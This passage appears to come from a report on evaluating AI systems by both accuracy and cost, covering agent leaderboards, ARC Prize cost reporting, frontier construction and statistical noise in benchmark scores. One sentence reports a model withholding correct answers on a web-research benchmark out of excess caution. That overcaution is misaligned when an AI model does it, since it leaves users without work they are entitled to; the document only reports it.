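A developer who measures both accuracy and cost can also optimise for both. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, where a system passed if it retrieved every article needed to answer the question. They started from DSPy, a framework that improves prompts automatically by adding up to eight worked examples. Examples tend to raise accuracy, but they also add to the cost of every question.

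Their modified version searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. It varied the number and choice of examples, the temperature and the use of formatting instructions. They used 100 questions for the search and another 200 for the test:

| Model | Design | Accuracy | Cost per 100 questions | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Formatting instructions only | 37.7% | $0.07 | none |
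| GPT-3.5 | DSPy, worked examples | 47.0% | $0.38 | $0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | DSPy, random search for examples | 49.5% | $0.38 | $2.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | Joint optimisation | 50.9% | $0.17 | $2.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | Formatting instructions only | 52.7% | $0.11 | none |
| Llama-3-70B | DSPy, worked examples | 62.2% | $0.66 | $0.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | DSPy, random search for examples | 61.7% | $0.64 | $4.82 |
| Llama-3-70B | Joint optimisation | 60.1% | $0.37 | $3.84 |

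Joint optimisation cut the running cost of GPT-3.5 by more than half without lowering its accuracy. With Llama, it cut the cost by about 40%, but the model answered three or four fewer questions correctly out of 200.

Joint optimisation saves money only once its savings per question add up to more than the one-off cost of the search. With GPT-3.5, it costs $2.69 more to set up than DSPy's worked examples but saves about $0.0021 per question, so it breaks even after roughly 1,300 questions. The break-even point for Llama is almost the same. Compared with random search, which also has a large set-up cost, joint optimisation is cheaper almost from the start.

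Developers who optimised prompts only for GPT-3.5 would have missed a bigger improvement from switching to Llama. With only formatting instructions and no search, Llama was more accurate than the best GPT-3.5 design and cost a third less per question.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HumanEval and HotPotQA are small tests of narrow skills. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) extended cost-controlled testing to nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. It tested nine models with several scaffolds in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run.

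For each benchmark, the researchers plotted accuracy against cost in dollars and drew the frontier as a convex hull, which accounts for mixtures of two systems. This removes more systems than ordinary domination does. Among the invented systems from the first section, E scores 74% for $0.50, and no single system dominates it. But sending half of the questions to B and half to D also costs $0.50 on average and scores 78.5%, so E is not on the hull.

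The hull also starts from a point with zero accuracy and zero cost, because a user can always choose not to run an agent. The cheapest system is therefore no longer automatically on the hull. If a sixth invented system scored 1% for $0.01, using A for half of the questions and leaving the rest unanswered would cost the same and score 30%.

On average, fewer than a third of the tested models were on a benchmark's frontier:

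| Model | Benchmarks on whose frontier it appears |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 4 of 9 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 4 of 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 1 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with or without reasoning | 1 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 9 |

Opus 4.1, the most expensive model to run, was on the frontier for only one benchmark. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, so it needed a clear lead in accuracy to be on the frontier. When cost was measured in tokens instead of dollars, it was on three of eight frontiers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well largely because it cost only $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and it may be of little use to a buyer who needs high accuracy.

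On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis and visualisation, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Liu found double counting in many of the leaderboard's runs, but even if it had affected only GPT-5's figure here, o4-mini would still cost less than half as much.

An agent's accuracy and cost depended on its scaffold as well as its model. Kapoor and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one on two benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the general-purpose one was usually cheaper, so choosing between them normally meant trading accuracy against cost. The best scaffold also varied by model. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

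To illustrate the effect of scaffolds on that benchmark, they compare GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. The two agents' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. Because the agents differ in both model and scaffold, the comparison does not show how much of the ninefold cost difference comes from each.

### Why more reasoning did not always help

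The leaderboard's most surprising result is that higher reasoning effort often failed to improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at a lower and a higher setting, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort raised accuracy in 15 combinations and gave equal or lower accuracy in the other 21. Their abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties, so the reductions alone may not be a majority.

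If higher effort were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, chance alone would produce a split of 21 to 15 or wider about 40% of the time. Several of the benchmarks are also small. Each of the 50 airline tasks, for example, is worth two percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence that more reasoning does harm, but they count against the assumption that it reliably helps agents.

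Another possible explanation is that the leaderboard may have given Anthropic's models too little extra reasoning to make a difference. For these models, "high" effort meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software that connected the scaffolds to the models. Epoch AI found large gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science and mathematics questions with budgets of at least 16,000 tokens. A small token budget can't explain the results for o4-mini, which used OpenAI's own low and high settings.

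Agents also fail for reasons that longer thinking does not fix. On three benchmarks whose logs the researchers analysed, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The instructions for AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, tell agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer there because it was not sure enough, and further reflection could make a model even more cautious.

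Using extra compute to check work with tools looks more promising. Agents that did this, for instance by writing tests or comparing search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they were going to solve anyway. But a test can reveal a problem in the agent's environment, such as a missing file, that the agent would not discover by reasoning alone.

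### How ARC Prize came to report cost

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by AI researcher François Chollet, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* shows that the leaderboard had a cost limit from the beginning, but costs attracted little attention until OpenAI's o3.

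In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the higher-compute version made 1,024 attempts at each task.

Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the smaller version had cost $6,677 on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, but that the cost of the larger version, which earned the higher score, was undisclosed. Multiplying the smaller version's cost by 172 gives about $2,900 per puzzle for the larger one, or $1.1 million in all. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the benchmark, estimated $200 per task for the smaller version and $20,000 for the larger. The two estimates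 for the smaller version differ twelvefold mainly because they assume different prices. According to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, the $200 figure uses the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro.

The same article describes wide criticism of ARC-AGI for ignoring compute budgets. This criticism is a little unfair, since the benchmark had a $10,000 limit, but the scores of 75.7% and 87.5% alone did not show how much more the second cost. With ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, ARC Prize published a cost per task beside each score. Figures collected by eWeek include 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.004 per task and 1% for o1-pro at $200. Flash therefore dominated a system that cost 50,000 times as much. A panel of people averaged 60% at $17 per task.

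ARC Prize now calculates costs from retail prices and often tests a model at several reasoning levels. It bases each result on a single run. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, and it states on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that it shows only systems below that amount.

In practice the limit has not held. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of interactive games whose rules the player must discover, and a game can take many model calls. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 went over $10,000 on 55 games and announces a hard limit per game. GPT-6 Astra's runs in September 2026 cost far more, as these figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show:

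| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

ARC Prize calls a scaffold a harness. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

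In both harnesses, higher effort made the run cheaper, because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves, and therefore fewer model calls, to finish a game. With the Standard harness, maximum effort also scored highest, so it dominates all three lower settings. Choosing less reasoning to save money would have cost $22,000 more and lowered the score by 24 points.

The harness made an even larger difference. Every Provider Adapter run in the table dominates every Standard run. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things again.

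ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how few actions a model takes as well as how many games it solves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is the ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the model needed, squared and capped at 1. If a person takes 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets 1%. Reasoning between actions does not affect the score, so the dollar figure is the only part of the result that reflects how much a model spent on it.

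Providers' special settings have caused disputes about fairness. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 38.3% by turning on retained reasoning and condensed histories. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the settings and the cost are clear. ARC Prize reports results from the two harnesses separately, so readers can compare models under the same conditions and also see what each can do with its provider's own tools.

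By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 first on ARC-AGI-2 with 95.8% and on ARC-AGI-3 with 100%. The 100% came from the Provider Adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that with the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries tied for first with 98.5%, so only the cheapest of them can be on the frontier, but the results table gives no costs.

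ARC Prize also runs competitions with tight compute limits. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task. The best entry of 2026 scored 91.25%. These scores show what developers can achieve under a cost limit, but they are not directly comparable with those of the commercial models, which were tested on a different set of tasks.

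### What is possible and what is worth buying

Researchers who want to know what AI can do may object to these limits. The larger o3 run was very expensive for solving puzzles, but it showed that a language model could solve almost nine tenths of them. An evaluator with a $10,000 limit would have missed that. A budget that makes sense for a customer could also lead researchers to abandon a promising method before anyone has reduced its cost.

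In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this objection by separating two uses of a benchmark. *Model evaluation* is a scientific question about which changes to a model's training or design improve it. Dollar costs are a poor measure here because they change while the model stays the same, and a large company may offer lower prices because of its scale. Researchers can compare training compute or the number of parameters instead. *Downstream evaluation* helps a developer choose a system for a product, so the price the developer will pay is what matters.

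Cost measures that suit researchers, such as the number of active parameters, can mislead buyers. Mistral, a French AI company, promoted one of its models with a chart that used active parameters in place of cost. Its Mixtral 8x7B appeared on the chart to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama.

The way questions are presented in a benchmark can also distort costs. In NovelQA, which contains about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, a model reads a whole novel and then answers all the questions about it at once. This is an efficient way to test whether the model can handle long texts. Kapoor and colleagues compared it with retrieval, in which the model receives only a few relevant passages. Both methods got about 68% of the answers right, but retrieval cost $52.80, while reading whole novels cost $99.80.

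For a reader who asks one question about a new novel, sending the whole book to the model costs about $1.12, while retrieval costs about $0.05. Retrieval is therefore about twenty times cheaper for this use, although NovelQA makes it look only half as expensive. Prompt caching would narrow the gap for someone who asks several questions in a row, but not for the first question. NovelQA is still a good test of models, but a company building a service for readers would need a version that asks questions one at a time.

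The objection to budgets is strongest when a researcher claims only that something is possible, because one success establishes that, whatever it cost. A claim that one design is better than another still needs a comparison at similar spending. The HumanEval experiment used dollars for this scientific purpose, which works because most of the spending was on GPT-4 calls. A change in GPT-4's price would therefore barely change the cost ratios between those systems.

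Unlimited spending is also easier to defend than unreported spending. OpenAI could make 1,024 attempts at each ARC puzzle and still publish the number of attempts, the tokens used and the price. Readers could then see that o3 scored 87.5% with very heavy sampling, and researchers with a new method would know how much compute to give o3 in a fair comparison.

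## Drawing a frontier from noisy results

Evaluators draw a frontier either as a staircase of undominated systems, as in the customer-service frontier, or as a convex hull, which also allows for mixtures of systems, as in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Both depend on measured scores, so some systems might drop off the frontier if the evaluator asked different questions.

### Staircase or convex hull

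A staircase shows the best accuracy that a single system offers at each cost. In the five-system example, a user who can pay between $0.10 and $0.50 per question gets B's 72%. At $0.50, E raises this to 74%, and no system does better until D, at $0.90.

A convex hull joins the points with straight lines, on the assumption that a user can split questions at random between two systems. If a share q of the questions goes to D and the rest to B, then on average

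cost = (1 − q) × $0.10 + q × $0.90

accuracy = (1 − q) × 72% + q × 85%

With q = 1/2, this gives the 78.5% at $0.50 that keeps E off the hull. Sending only 15% of the questions to D would match E's 74% at an average cost of $0.22.

To find the hull, an evaluator starts at the cheapest system and moves to whichever more accurate system adds the most accuracy per extra dollar, then repeats from there. From A, the step to B adds 150 percentage points per dollar, far more than the steps to E or D. From B, the step to D adds 16 points per dollar and the step to E adds 5, so the hull consists of A, B and D.

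This choice determines whether a single call to GPT-4, one of the main baselines in the HumanEval experiment, is on the frontier. It is on the staircase, because nothing cheaper was as accurate. Kapoor and colleagues left it off their frontier because sending 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same and score about 1.6 points higher.

A hull can leave out many of the systems on the staircase and still show nearly the same trade-off. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) tested ways of assigning models to the roles in an agent workflow. On HotPotQA, 15 assignments were on the staircase, and only six of those were on the hull. On all eight benchmarks, the assignments on the hull alone accounted for more than 99.9% of the area under the staircase. The choice between hull and staircase therefore matters more to someone considering a particular system than to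 someone who wants the overall trade-off.

Mixing is realistic for a company that handles many separate questions and cares about its average accuracy and total bill, such as one that labels a million product reviews. It makes less sense in several other cases:

- Someone with a single question gets either B's answer or D's, and never a 78.5% system.
- A firm limit of $0.50 on each question rules out D altogether, which makes E the most accurate choice.
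- A hospital that has to validate every system it uses would pay for validation twice.
- Customers may object if chance decides who gets the better service.

When models can be mixed, the simplest method is to split questions between them at random. *RouterBench* (2024) uses the best random mixture as a simple router, a program that decides which model answers each question. A router that reads the question can do better by saving the expensive model for hard ones. In *MMR-Bench* (2026), which covers questions that include images, trained routers beat the single-model frontier on all six datasets shown. On two datasets, the routers came close to the best accuracy while sending only a small share of questions to expensive models.

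### Logarithmic cost axes

Costs often vary a hundredfold, so many charts use a logarithmic cost axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. This spreads out the points for cheap systems so readers can tell them apart. On a linear axis, the four cheapest customer-service systems would crowd into the first 5% of the chart, because the axis would have to extend to $191, the cost of Claude Opus 5.

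The drawback is that the chart no longer shows how many dollars separate two systems. B costs 8 cents more per question than A, and D costs 40 cents more than E. On a logarithmic axis, the gap between A and B is nearly three times as wide as the gap between E and D, because the ratio of B's cost to A's is larger than the ratio of D's to E's.

Mixtures also become curves on a logarithmic chart. A straight line from B to D on that chart passes through 78.5% at $0.30, but a real mixture at that cost can send only a quarter of its questions to D, so it scores 75.25%. The straight line would wrongly exclude another system that scored 77% for $0.30. Evaluators should calculate the hull in dollars first and then draw the mixtures as curves.

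Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that charts with a logarithmic cost axis can make expensive progress look steady. If accuracy rises in a straight line on such a chart, each equal gain multiplies the cost by the same factor. For example, if each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points, going from 60% to 90% costs a thousand times as much. Plain repeated sampling often gives nearly straight lines too, at least for accuracies between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line is not evidence of efficient reasoning.

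The same essay criticises a chart of OpenAI's o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI. The o3 points were higher than the o1 points but also much further to the right, and the high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. Because nobody had tested the two models at the same cost, the chart could not show how much of the improvement came from a better model. Testing both models over an overlapping range of costs would have made it possible to compare them.

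### Why the frontier flatters its members

A measured score depends partly on luck, because a system may happen to get questions that suit it. A system joins the frontier only if it outscores every cheaper one, which a lucky system is more likely to do. The scores on a frontier are therefore too high on average, even if each measurement is unbiased.

Suppose ten systems have the same true accuracy but different costs. The true frontier contains only the cheapest. In a test, the second cheapest joins it if it happens to outscore the cheapest, which has a probability of 1/2. The third joins if it has the highest score of the first three, with a probability of 1/3, and so on. Ignoring ties, the expected number of systems on the frontier is

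1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

Chance alone therefore produces a frontier of about three systems and makes it look as if paying more buys better results. If the true accuracy is 70% and the benchmark has 100 questions, the best of the ten scores averages about 77% when their random errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, that average falls to about 75%, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together and doesn't help one system beat another.

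The cheapest system is an exception, since it is on the frontier whatever it scores. The most expensive system on the frontier had to outscore every other system on the chart, so its score is especially likely to be inflated if it had close rivals.

Research on noisy optimisation describes the same problem. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) separates errors of inclusion, where a dominated option appears on the frontier, from errors of exclusion, where an undominated one is missing. A single inflated score can cause both, because it may put a cheap system on the frontier and displace a better, more expensive one. In an example from *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021), the observed values of options on the frontier differed from their true values by more than one standard deviation of the noise, on average.

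In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation, known as the winner's curse, on ordinary accuracy leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average difference, because the samples were smaller than the benchmark and therefore noisier.

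On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, the two joint leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation of the top score was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the two largest values on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing leaders on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The leader's accuracy on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. Because the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes about four times as many tasks. These figures are for the top of an accuracy ranking. A frontier would need its own calculation, since each system on it competes mainly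 with systems that cost the same or less.

Luck can distort a frontier even more when the best setting is chosen separately for each question. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped models at many points in their reasoning and sampled 16 answers at each point. Models that reasoned to the end were 9.03 points less accurate than at their best stopping point. But if a model's true accuracy were 50% at every stopping point, an estimate from 16 answers would have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and the best of many stopping points would usually look much better than the last. Part of the nine-point gap may therefore come from picking the highest of many noisy estimates.

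### Which systems and which average

A frontier also depends on which systems the evaluator included. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, the customer-service frontier would have five members instead of three, because GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 would join GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna with their scores unchanged. A company that cannot use Flash should redraw the frontier without it.

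Developers can also improve their chances by testing many variants and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates the expected gain from choosing the best of N variants as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of their observed scores. For 50 variants this is 2.8 standard deviations, though the formula somewhat overestimates the gain. Some of the gain is real if the variants differ in quality, but the part due to luck disappears when customers use the model. Developers can easily create many variants of one model by changing its reasoning setting or scaffold.

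When a chart combines several benchmarks, the averaging method can affect whether an expensive setting looks worthwhile. In Prucs and colleagues' results, raising gpt-oss-20b from medium to high effort added 23.4 points on AIME 2025 but lowered its GSM8K score by half a point. If both benchmarks count equally, high effort leads by more than 11 points. But GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and AIME 2025 has 30, so when every question counts equally, both settings score 92.6%. High effort then appears to add cost with almost no gain in accuracy.

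Both averages are valid. A buyer whose work resembles competition mathematics should care about the AIME result, even though AIME has few questions. Plotting a separate frontier for each benchmark avoids having to choose between the averages, but it requires more charts.

### How many steps are real

Srinivasan and Menzies tested whether the steps on real frontiers could be due to chance. They used 262 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on seven benchmarks. Each run is one execution of an agent with a particular model, scaffold and settings. They drew a frontier for each benchmark and compared each system on it with the next more expensive one for accuracy.

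Both systems in a comparison had attempted the same tasks, so Srinivasan and Menzies used the exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results. It ignores tasks that both systems passed or both failed and looks only at those where they disagreed. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Suppose they disagree on m tasks and the same system wins every time. The chance of a result this one-sided, in favour of either system, is

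p = 2 × (1/2)^m

Five disagreements that all favor the same model give p = 0.0625, and six give p = 0.031. Researchers usually require p to be below 0.05, so at least six are needed. The smallest gap the test can detect on a benchmark with n tasks is 6/n, which is 12.5 percentage points for 48 tasks and 1.1 points for the 555 customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 5 finished five tasks behind Flash, so this test could not have detected the gap even if every disagreement had favored Flash.

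Systems usually win some disagreements each, which raises the requirement. If they disagree on 40 tasks, the better one must win at least 27 of them, a lead of 14 tasks instead of six. The last column of the table shows the true gap that a benchmark would detect 80% of the time, according to simulations based on how often the real systems disagreed:

| Benchmark | Runs | Tasks | Unresolved frontier steps | Smallest resolvable gap | True gap detected 80% of the time |
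|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 34 | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
| USACO (programming contests) | 15 | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 38 | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 61 | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 35 | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 47 | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
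| AssistantBench (web research) | 32 | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

In total, 27 of the 35 steps were unresolved, meaning there were too few tasks to distinguish the gap from chance. USACO, with by far the most tasks, was the only benchmark on which every step was resolved. On AssistantBench, the best and worst runs were 15.2 points apart, less than the smallest gap the test could resolve, so no two of its 32 runs could be separated.

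Srinivasan and Menzies also corrected for the number of comparisons. The 34 SWE-bench runs make 561 pairs, and testing each at the 0.05 level could produce about 28 false differences even if all the runs were equally good. The correction limits the expected share of false findings among the differences judged significant. It had little effect on the share of SWE-bench pairs left unresolved, which was 36.9% without it and 40.1% with it.

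The choice of test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the exact test is too cautious, with false alarms in about 2% of cases on average instead of the permitted 5%. It recommends the mid-p variant. When one system wins all m disagreements, this variant gives p = (1/2)^m, so five disagreements are enough for significance at the 5% level. The smallest resolvable gap on 48 tasks then falls to 10.4 points, which is still far too large for most comparisons between leading systems.

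### Unresolved does not mean equal

The most accurate SWE-bench run cost $170.78 for 48 tasks. A run that cost $34.16 solved seven fewer tasks (14.6 points), and the test did not find the difference significant. The gap exceeds the 12.5-point minimum for significance, but that minimum assumes that the cheaper run solved nothing the most accurate run missed. If the cheaper run solved two such tasks, the most accurate run must have solved nine that the cheaper run missed, which gives p = 0.065 even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

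The test's failure to find a difference doesn't show that the cheaper run is as good. The cheaper run solved seven fewer tasks, and a test on a benchmark this small would often fail to detect a real difference of 14.6 points. The leader's score is probably a little inflated because it was the highest of 34, but the leader may still be much better.

To claim that two systems are practically equal, an evaluator has to show that a large difference is unlikely. Srinivasan and Menzies checked how often the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy stayed within 10 points of zero. On SWE-bench, it did so for only 4.8% of pairs. For nearly all the others, a difference large enough to matter to a software team remained possible.

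Unresolved differences can also add up. Z may be clearly better than X even if the differences between X and Y and between Y and Z are both unresolved. An evaluator who deleted every unresolved step from a frontier could therefore discard a real improvement spread over several small steps. Keeping all the points and marking the unresolved steps is safer.

### Finding a system without testing everything

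More tasks would resolve more steps, but agents are expensive to test. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed the recorded results as if they were paying for each attempt, to look for cheaper ways to choose an agent. The most successful method was successive halving, which gives every candidate about the same small budget for test tasks, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats with the rest.

The target was to choose a suitable run 80% of the time. A run was suitable if it fit a limit on running costs and its accuracy was either the best within that limit or not measurably different from the best. On SWE-bench, successive halving reached the target for $353.62, or 6.6% of the cost of testing every run on every task. Testing every run on randomly chosen tasks reached it for $755.98. Successive halving was the cheapest of five methods on six benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the seventh.

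The target is easy to meet on a benchmark whose results don't distinguish between systems. On SciCode, every pair was unresolved, so any affordable run counted as a success. Choosing the best run is harder. With a quarter of the full testing budget, successive halving picked the most accurate affordable SWE-bench run only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were just 1.4 points less accurate on average.

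The 6.6% figure also depends on the evaluator knowing each attempt's cost in advance, which is rarely the case with agents. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks. It overspent its SWE-bench budget in every trial at the 10% level, but by only $3.04 on average. With very small budgets, it could drop an expensive run before testing it.

Successive halving suits a buyer who wants one system, but it maps a frontier poorly because it drops candidates for low accuracy and so stops early on the cheap systems at the lower end. Shan and colleagues designed a sampling method for finding the whole frontier. It stops testing a model once there is enough evidence to tell whether the model is on the frontier, and they proved that the error rate stays below a level the evaluator chooses in advance. Their method compares models on several skills,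 so an evaluator would have to adapt it to include cost.

### Error bars for a published frontier

An error bar is useful only if readers know what kind of variation it covers. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents. Buyers usually care about generalized accuracy, and its error bar has to include the variation that comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. For a system that scores 80% on 555 questions, that variation alone gives a 95% interval of about 3.3 points either way.

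Running the same system again also changes its score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination and temperature setting. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and choosing the number of runs based on the size of the improvement researchers hope to detect.

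Repeated runs cannot make up for too few questions. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their jointly optimised GPT-3.5 design five times, its accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 54.0%. All five runs used the same 200 questions, and the choice of questions adds about 7 points of uncertainty either way. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ranks models on coding problems. It distinguishes only three of 15 pairs of neighbouring models when the analysis includes variation between problems and between runs. Even without the variation between runs, it distinguishes only three or four.

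A researcher who claims that a training method works better also has to consider variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same model three times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. The scores ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%, a spread of 7.7 points, while the choice of questions accounted for about 3.4 points either way. A buyer can ignore variation between runs because they get one finished model, not the average result of a training method.

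Error bars on individual points can also overlap when the difference between two systems is statistically significant. Suppose X solves 350 of 500 questions and Y solves 330, including 40 that only X solves and 20 that only Y solves. Their separate 95% intervals are roughly 66% to 74% and 62% to 70%, which overlap. The interval for the difference, calculated from the paired results, is 1 to 7 percentage points in X's favour. A frontier should therefore show an interval for the difference between neighbouring systems as well as for each system. *ROM* (2026), which tests a way of stopping unnecessary reasoning, reports such paired comparisons. Its method scored higher than the unmodified model in 22 of 25 settings, but the improvement was statistically significant in only 14.

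Readers also need to know how securely each system holds its place. An evaluator can estimate this with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and use the same set for every system.
2. Recalculate each system's accuracy and cost, and redraw the frontier.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report how often each system is on the frontier.

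*STARE* (2026) resampled the videos used to test agents that answer questions about long videos. One method was on the frontier in 11 of 18 test settings on the original videos, and in about nine on average across the resamples, with a 95% range of six to twelve. Some frontiers are much more stable. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of methods for shortening a model's reasoning, two methods on one frontier stayed on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of resamples, though nearby methods occasionally joined them.

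The bootstrap starts from the observed scores, so these frequencies do not correct the inflation caused by selection. An evaluator with enough questions can choose the frontier using half of them and report its members' scores on the other half. With fewer questions, a correction like Xu and colleagues' is more practical.

A chart showing all of this would be hard to read, so it could show intervals for accuracy and cost, with unresolved steps as dashed lines, and leave the membership frequencies to a table. The evaluator should also list every system and setting tested, including those that did badly, and publish each one's result and cost on every question. Readers could then redraw the frontier for the systems they can use and check which of its steps are resolved.

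## Comparing two systems when neither dominates

Evaluators can rank A, B, E and D without estimating how much a correct answer is worth to the user, but they then have to fix something else, such as a budget or a target accuracy, and that choice often determines which system ranks first.

### At a fixed budget

The usual method is to set a budget and compare accuracy. A buyer who can spend at most $0.05 per question has to use A, and the staircase shows which system is most accurate at higher budgets. Every system on the frontier is the most accurate at some budget, so this method helps only a buyer who has already set a budget.

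When systems have score curves, the evaluator compares both curves at the same budget. Suppose B can also take a majority vote over several answers, and D can run at low reasoning effort, as in the earlier example:

| Budget per question | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 72% (one answer) | cannot run |
| $0.30 | 76% (vote of three) | 75% (low effort) |
| $0.90 | 77% (vote of nine) | 85% (high effort) |

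B leads by one point at $0.30 and D leads by eight points at $0.90, so if an evaluator published only one of these sets of results, the ranking would depend on which set they chose.

As METR explains in a review of such measures, a single budget is enough if the curves flatten early, because a larger budget would give nearly the same scores. The choice of budget matters when accuracy is still rising. Some evaluators also set a low budget so that the strongest models don't pass almost every task and become impossible to tell apart. This makes sense for a test designer, but a budget chosen this way is unrelated to what a buyer can afford.

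Reporting the budget at which the two curves cross is often more useful. METR does this for agents and people with its *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. In the example, the curves cross between $0.30 and $0.90, so a buyer with $0.20 per question can choose B without knowing the exact point. The crossing is hard to locate when the curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either score can move it a long way.

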